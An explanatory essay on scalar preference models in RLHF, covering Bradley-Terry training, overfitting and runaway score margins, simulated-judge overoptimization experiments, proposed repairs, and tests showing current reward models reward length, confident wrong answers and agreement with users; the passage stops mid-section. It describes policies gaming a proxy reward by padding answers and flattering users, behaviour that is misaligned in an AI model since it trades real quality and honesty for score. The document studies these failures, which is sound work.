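# Why scalar preference models overfit and hide their reasons, and the interpretable alternatives

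## How a scalar preference model is trained and used

A preference model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like an AI system's response. The standard kind is called "scalar" because it takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for better. Most papers use the term "reward model" instead, because developers use the number as a reward when they train chatbots. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. It is appealing because people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, even when they could not write down a rule for what makes an answer good.

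*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) named two weaknesses of scalar preference models. A model can overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and its single score gives little indication of what it rewards. Several groups have since tried to build or explain the score with named features, written principles or checklists. Whether this helps depends on which failure the standard model has, because "overfit" and "opaque" each cover more than one.

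### From one human choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to refreeze thawed chicken. Response A says it is safe if the chicken thawed in the fridge, but that the texture may suffer. Response B is a plain "yes". A human labeller reads both and picks A. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one data point. The labeller gives no reason and does not record how much better A was.

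To learn from such choices, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. Then the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

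If the model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

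For the chicken question, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31 for the same scores. Each training step pushes the gap wider in favour of the chosen response. The strength of the push equals the probability the model still assigns to the rejected response, which is 0.27 here but only 0.02 once the gap reaches 4. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it, though the loss never quite reaches zero.

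*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields this formula. Every response has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each labeller perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give a different classical model, Thurstone's.) The model therefore treats disagreement between people only as noise around one shared value. If half the labellers want short answers and half want long ones, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as if nobody cared about length.

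### The scalar head

The function $r$ is a language model with its last layer replaced. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and, at each token, computes a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer normally turns that vector into a prediction of the next token. In its place, developers usually attach a small linear layer called the scalar head, which takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the response and returns a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains this construction with code. Training usually adjusts the head and the network underneath it together.

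The network has to estimate scores from far fewer comparisons per response than a chatbot leaderboard has per chatbot. On LMArena, a public website, visitors vote between the replies of two anonymous chatbots, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues cite 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 per chatbot, so each chatbot's rating is close to a summary of its own record. In a preference dataset, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses share $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The network must also score responses that nobody has compared.

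A response's score is thus a prediction from its hidden state. Any property of the text that the hidden state encodes and that happens to correlate with winning can raise the score.

The comparisons also leave the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined. If you add 100 to the score of every response to the chicken question, the gaps between the scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that for any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + c(x)$ imply identical preferences, because $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. A 1.2 on the chicken question and a 0.9 on a tax question therefore do not establish which answer is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over the dataset, but that is a convention. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would supply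 the missing information. Common practice leaves them out, though Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in doing so.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The language model, called the policy, writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy needs no retraining, and the unknown $c(x)$ doesn't affect the ranking because all the responses answer the same prompt. Researchers also use best-of-n for experiments, because raising $n$ optimizes the score harder without the many settings of a reinforcement learning run. Go and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses per prompt.

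The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. It writes a response, receives the score as its reward, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this drifts towards whatever the preference model scores highest, sensible or not, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given prompt the policy $\pi$ maximizes

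$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that were rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

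This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by an exponential of the score. With $\beta = 1$, the gap of 1.0 on the chicken question makes A about 2.7 times as likely relative to B as before. With $\beta = 0.05$, a value that a 2025 training study used, the factor would be $e^{20}$, roughly 485 million. Real runs only approximate this optimum, in a limited number of small steps, but the formula suggests that a modest error in the score can greatly change the policy.

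Sun and colleagues argue that a preference model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-n, but under a KL penalty the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because the scores appear in the exponent of the formula for the optimal policy.

### Where these models stand now

In the November 2026 revision of the book, Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry kind as the basis of most preference tuning. But preference tuning has become a smaller part of training. Developers now rely heavily on rewards that a program can check for mathematics and code, leaving style, helpfulness and open-ended questions to the scalar preference model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses, including filtering training data and automated searches for bad behaviour.

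Published training recipes differ in how they score answers. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes combining rule-based checks, language models that act as judges, and "outcome reward models", a term that covers several kinds of trained scorer. It rates the trained scorers as efficient and low in variance but easier for the policy to exploit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar models. For tasks without a checkable answer, its developers wrote rubrics and used the policy as the judge, training it to judge and to answer at the same time. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish full recipes, so it is hard to say how typical either approach is.

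Preference models are usually tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most prompts have one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Fein and colleagues (2026) still found the same model in the lead. But the general-purpose judges in the 2025 comparison are now several generations old, so that comparison is weak evidence that scalar models beat today's judges.

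A preference model's benchmark score is a better guide to its performance in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. Across 113 preference models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results from best-of-16 sampling. They also tried 17 models in reinforcement learning, where those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results fell sharply when the preference model and the policy came from different model lineages, regardless of the preference model's benchmark score.

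Two public training datasets come up repeatedly. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices between pairs of assistant replies, judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) pairs answers to questions on public web forums and uses readers' votes in place of a labeller's choice.

### What "overfitting" can mean

In the strict statistical sense, a model overfits when it fits noise in its sample. Some labels are mistakes or nearly random choices, and a large network can memorize them. A second model trained on a different sample from the same source then gives noticeably different scores. Using more data helps, and so does making fewer passes through it. The usual advice is a single pass, or epoch, but this may be too strict, since eight of the eighteen best models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through the data twice. How the pairs are batched also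 matters. According to Lambert, labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked up to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 overlapping pairs. Shuffling those pairs through the dataset as if they were independent made the model overfit, so the developers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

A model can avoid all of this and still fit regularities that hold only in its dataset. Suppose the labellers on one project favoured bulleted lists. Every sample from that project will reflect this bias, and more data from the same labellers will only strengthen the model's preference for lists. A held-out test set from the project will share the bias, so it will count that preference as correct. Bulleted lists are then a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with preferred responses in the dataset but doesn't make a response better. Detecting this requires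 evidence from outside the dataset, such as judgements from other labellers or pairs of responses that differ only in that feature.

Optimization can also lead the policy to produce responses unlike any in the data. The labelled responses came from ordinary sampling, while best-of-256 or a long reinforcement learning run selects for the highest scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Zhao gives the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. Longer answers in that dataset really are better, but a policy optimized against the score then pads its answers well past the point where length helps. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The KL penalty guards against this by limiting how far the policy can move from familiar responses. It does much less about a preference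 for bulleted lists, which the policy can satisfy without producing unusual responses.

Papers tend to use "overfitting" for all of these. Go and colleagues introduce it as the fitting of spurious correlations, but in one of their main tests they train two models on separate halves of the data and measure how far the scores diverge. This tests for sample noise, and two models that had learned the same spurious correlation would pass.

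### What "opaque" can mean

Nobody can tell from the score which features raised it. Response A beat response B by 1.0. That margin could have come entirely from the condition about the fridge, from 0.8 for being longer and 0.2 for being right, or from 1.4 for accuracy minus 0.4 for the remark about texture. The last step of the calculation, $w \cdot h + b$, is a weighted sum, and anyone with the weights can read off every term. But the entries of $h$ have no names, so a list of several thousand contributions explains very little.

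The other complaint is that nobody can correct one feature alone, and this can remain true after the first problem is solved. A researcher can establish that a preference model overvalues length by giving it pairs that differ only in length, and still have no way to correct that feature separately. Retraining on better data changes the whole network and affects other features in ways that are hard to predict. Fein and colleagues make the same point about two common remedies: averaging several preference models and compressing the scores into a bounded range. Both moderate the score as a whole and cannot remove one spurious feature. Their own remedy, which deletes a direction from the hidden state, can do this for fairly simple features such as length, but it did not work for features like flattery of the user.

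## Why fitting comparisons overfits, and the simulated-judge experiments that measured it

Overfitting to noise follows almost directly from the Bradley-Terry loss. For a pair with score gap $g$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, which keeps falling as $g$ grows, so no finite gap fits a single label best.

### Runaway margins

Suppose 60% of people would prefer response A to response B. If 100 people label the pair and 60 of them pick A, the total loss is

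$$-60\log\sigma(g) - 40\log\sigma(-g).$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, at a gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The 40 dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. If only one person labels the pair and picks A, only the first kind of term remains, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A model that trains on this label until the gap reaches 4 gives A a 98% chance of winning. Averaged over everyone who might have labelled the pair, its loss is 1.62, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both responses equally. The single labeller picks B 40% of the time, and then the gap grows in the wrong direction.

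*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example in which this ruins a policy. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the good response with one bad response 1,000 times and with the other only once. The good response wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, in which case its best-fitting lead is infinite. It loses with probability 0.27, in which case the bad response gets an infinitely higher score and a policy trained on the scores converges to a response whose true score is 0.

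They also prove, more generally, that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fitted model does arbitrarily badly on new comparisons with probability at least 0.09. This bound comes from multiplying two probabilities. If one response appears in each of $n$ comparisons with probability $1/n$, it appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, and its only label is then wrong with probability 0.27.

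In these examples each response has its own freely adjustable score. A neural network does not reach the infinite gap, for two reasons. It shares its weights across all pairs, so it cannot easily change one gap alone. The gradient from a pair also shrinks as the gap grows, so the gap increases only with the logarithm of the number of training steps on that pair. Each pass through the data applies this gradient once per pair, and further passes apply it again using the same labels. This is consistent with an observation from the InstructGPT work, which Zhu and colleagues set out to explain, that loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after one epoch.

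The KL penalty gives little protection here. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates an argument that Azar, Rowland and colleagues made in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, that with one label per pair the fitted gap goes to infinity and the policy then overfits regardless of the weight on the penalty. This happens because the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by the exponential of the gap divided by that weight, $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the true gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a gap of 4 multiplies them by about $2 \times 10^{17}$. An infinite gap reduces the probability of B to zero for every value of $\beta$.

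This problem is worse for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the preference model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues regard the separately trained preference model as an important source of regularization, which DPO loses.

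Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared error in place of the logarithm. It pulls the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios towards $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 for $\beta = 0.1$, so a single label has a finite target. But the target is the same whether 60% or 99% of people would have agreed with the labeller, because one label contains no information about the level of agreement. Estimating the strength of the preference requires other, similar pairs.

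### Correlated features

Relying on similar pairs also has a drawback. If labellers always picked the more accurate response in 100 pairs, and that response was also the longer one in 90 of them, the rule "pick the longer" is right 90% of the time. It will also be right about 90% of the time on held-out pairs from the same source.

Whether a network learns this rule depends on how well it can detect accuracy, which is harder to read off a text than length. Suppose the network's hidden state identifies the more accurate response in 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then weights each cue by its log odds. Apparent accuracy contributes $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to the gap and length contributes $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Whenever the two cues conflict, the model follows length, which is correct in 69% of the conflicts on this dataset.

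As with the labellers who favoured bulleted lists, more data from the same source would only make the estimates of 1.39 and 2.20 more precise. A policy optimized against the score will pad its answers, because adding words is much easier than adding correct facts, and the score rises just as much when extra length no longer indicates accuracy. Fein and colleagues have since tested current models for this bias.

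Only the ten pairs in which the shorter response was more accurate could have taught the network otherwise. If the dataset had contained 50 pairs of each kind, the weight on length would have been $\log 1 = 0$. This suggests that this failure depends more on which pairs people label than on how many, though balancing the pairs only helps with features that somebody thought to balance.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

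The mechanisms so far assume that every response has a true score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses in which the group's preferences have no such score, although each person is perfectly consistent. Call the responses brief, detailed and cautious:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
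| Person 1 | cautious | brief | detailed |
| Person 2 | detailed | cautious | brief |
| Person 3 | brief | detailed | cautious |

Two of the three people prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to brief. A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle, so every such model gets at least one of these majority preferences wrong.

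The dataset determines which part the model gets wrong. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, not its win rate against any particular one. If the data contain all three responses equally often, every average is one half and all three scores are equal. If brief and detailed each make up 45% of the sampled responses and cautious only 10%, the best-fitting scores are 0.24 for brief, 0 for cautious and −0.24 for detailed. The model then ranks brief above cautious, although two thirds of the people prefer cautious. If brief is the rare response instead, detailed scores highest.

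Their Theorem 2 shows more generally that if a Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, then sampling the same responses in some other proportions changes the gaps between their scores, even with unlimited data. In practice the responses are sampled from an earlier version of the policy, so the "true" score partly depends on which responses that policy produced.

Munos and colleagues would replace the scalar model with one that reads both responses and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. Its target for each pair doesn't depend on how the pairs were sampled. They would then look for a policy that no other policy beats. But dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't always remove the dependence on sampling. IPO rewards a policy for beating responses from a fixed sampling distribution, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula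 for the final policy that depends on both that distribution and the starting policy.

Ties cause a more ordinary misfit. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) reprints an HH-RLHF pair in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The labeller had to choose one, even though ten preference models from an earlier study gave the pair an average score gap of 0.0027.

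Liu and colleagues show that if labellers flip a coin when they see no difference, the fitted gap is too small, again even with unlimited data. If people call two equally good responses a tie half the time, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77. The order of the responses doesn't change, so this matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n. The shrinkage is unlikely to cancel the inflation from runaway margins, because ties have their effect on average over many labels, while runaway margins affect individual pairs. Language models rather than people labelled the ties in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the size of the effect in human data remains uncertain.

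### The simulated judge

If these arguments are right, optimizing a preference model's score will eventually stop improving the responses. Finding out when requires measuring the true quality of responses at many levels of optimization, and that many human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" preference model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores were defined as the true quality. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Go and colleagues later reused this design.

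The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred, and 10% of the pairs served as a test set. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they are very small and old by current standards.

One experiment used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among sampled answers to a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for individual questions fluctuate like this, and the curve becomes smooth only when averaged over many questions.

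For that average, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The curve below uses the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

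| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, here about 43 samples. Most of the gain arrives by 16 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow at first, so going from 16 to 256 samples would lose little gold reward while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they checked it at up to 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small amounts of optimization, because its slope is infinite at zero.

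Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, following a roughly logarithmic trend. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence may be harmful with one method and harmless with the other. The KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

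Training on more comparisons lowered the loss much more than repeating the same ones. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, and they mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They also calculate that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would never lower the gold reward. It would select partly for noise, and if the noise varied as much as the gold score, only half of any gain in proxy score would be real. Runaway margins could also contribute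 to the fall, because they produce a few enormous errors, which the calculation with normal noise excludes.

The curves probably understate how far a proxy departs from what people want. The gold model's preferences are always consistent and it never mislabels a pair, so the experiments omit cyclic preferences and labeller noise. Any bias toward length or lists that the gold model learned from its own human labellers also counts as true quality.

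### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

The derivation treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ lies about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick the best of about $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ therefore limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further cannot help and risks overoptimization.

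In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Doubling $M$ raises $\log M$ by 0.69, so it justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra KL. Labelling more comparisons also brings poor returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the simulated-judge experiment with a newer 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across dataset sizes, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and $M$ explained 57.1%.

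I would trust the slow growth more than the exact formula.

 

For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fits almost equally well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The formula fits clearly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about unseen responses, but the purpose of a preference model is to generalize to them. The experiments reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, and used a gold model in place of people.

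### Repairs that keep the single score

Scalar models have a convergence proof and several repairs in their favor. These mostly address noise and score margins that grow without limit, and none of them shows which features raise the score.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry network on top of fixed text embeddings recovers the true score gaps despite noisy labels. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences, and that true quality varies smoothly with the embedding. The network would even learn to separate accuracy from length eventually, if the data covered enough long, inaccurate answers and the labellers didn't care about length. If the labellers preferred long answers, the network would learn that preference.

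The number of comparisons needed may be very large. The error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-s/(s+D)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures smoothness and $D$ is the number of entries in the embedding. With $s = 2$ and $D = 2{,}000$, ten times as many comparisons reduce this factor by about 0.2%. Real preference models surely learn faster than this, probably because quality depends on far fewer than 2,000 directions, but in that case the theorem doesn't explain their success. The bound on score gaps also gets looser as one response becomes nearly certain to win, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

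Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing to stop score margins from growing without limit. After each epoch, the algorithm moves every label from 0 or 1 towards the probability that the model currently predicts. Pairs with many comparisons shape the model before their labels have moved much. A pair with one comparison has little influence on the model, so its label moves towards the model's initial prediction of 0.5 and stops widening the gap between the two scores. In the three-response example, this recovers the true scores. Smoothing should not correct a preference for a correlated feature such as length, because thousands of pairs support that preference and smoothing preserves well-supported patterns.

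An ensemble is a group of preference models trained on the same data, and disagreement between them serves as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores, again with a simulated judge.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that when 25% of the labels were wrong, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-n, while taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the latter two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

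Training an ensemble of large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scalar heads to one shared network and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, with one epoch of training instead of three. Both kinds of ensemble detect only errors on which their members differ, so they miss a rule that every member learned, such as "pick the longer response".

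A more recent repair changes the objective. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, treat the probability that people prefer the chosen response as unknown, and penalize the model for moving far from a prior belief in which every probability is equally likely. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best-fitting probability for a pair is

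$$\frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}.$$

This is 2/3 for $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 0.69, and 0.92 for $\lambda = 0.1$, a gap of 2.40. The best gap is finite in both cases, so fitting no longer drives the margin up without limit.

The theorem does not guarantee protection against overoptimization, although Hong and colleagues conclude that it does. It limits the gap only on pairs in the training data, while overoptimization happens on responses that the policy finds elsewhere. The limit also weakens in their main setup, where the model reads $N$ example comparisons before it scores anything and the penalty weight is $\lambda/N$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 16 examples, the best-fitting probability rises back to 0.994.

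The penalty made the model's behaviour more proportionate. Ideally, reversing a given share of the example comparisons would reverse the same share of the model's decisions. With 16 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.27 for a Bradley-Terry model trained to read examples, 0.25 for the new model without the penalty and 0.13 with it. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A policy trained on the new score solved 53.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained on a conventional preference model. But the two preference models were built on different base models, only the new one was given worked examples, and the policy trained on its score solved 50.2% of the problems when $\lambda = 0.5$.

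This model outputs a second number with each response's score, indicating how much evidence supports that score. If the model had learned to prefer longer answers, it would score a padded answer higher, and neither number would identify length as the reason.

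## What five current preference models turned out to reward

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reward for length alone could nearly replace a learned preference model. On a question-answering dataset, AI judges favoured the policy trained on length over the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned score. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which response people chose in the HH-RLHF dataset.

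Developers have since tried to train such biases away, and Fein and colleagues tested how well this worked in five open-weight preference models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained by the same procedure but from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older kind of network. It scores 26.4% on RewardBench 2, barely better than guessing, so it serves mainly as an example of early preference models.

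### Length

The length test uses school arithmetic problems because padding a correct solution does not make it wrong. For each problem, the researchers collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose rewrite of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). They counted how often each preference model scored each correct version above the incorrect answer. A model with no length bias would do equally well with both versions. The last column gives the result after a repair described later.

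| Preference model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they are about equally long. Its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from favoring longer answers. The four newer models favor shorter ones, and the Allen Institute's model scores 25 percentage points lower when the correct answer is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long responses.

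This overcorrection probably matters less in ordinary use than the table suggests. A small language model wrote the padding, so part of the drop may be a reasonable penalty for clumsy text. When the researchers sampled 64 ordinary answers to each arithmetic problem, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.02 to 0.03). On RewardBench 2, the same models gave longer responses higher scores, though this may be because the better responses there are longer.

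### Hedging and answer position

The researchers tested for overconfidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. An ideal preference model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

All five models penalized hedging too much. Across four sets of questions, they were less likely to score a correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The penalty was just as clear when both answers were wrong. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7% of the time. Training a policy on that score would strongly reward it for sounding certain when it is wrong.

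Answer position also affected the scores, but unevenly. The researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on arithmetic and 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's arithmetic accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

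### Agreement with the user

The sycophancy test adds the user's guess to the prompt. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where the preference model scored the correct answer highest without the guess, so switching to a user's wrong answer was clearly an error. Skywork-Qwen-8B switched in 24% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B in 43%, the Allen Institute's model in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

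Adding any opinion to the prompt seems to disturb some close rankings, so some of these switches probably have little to do with agreement. Even when the user suggested the *correct* answer, that answer kept the top score in only 89% of cases for Skywork-Llama-8B and 60% for DeBERTa.

It has also become less clear how much of this bias comes from human preferences. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, and no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A preference model therefore has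 to learn when to reward agreement, and a blanket penalty on agreement would be wrong.

### Familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues also tested whether preference models reward text that resembles the output of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how probable each response was under one of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine, and correlated this relative probability with the preference score.

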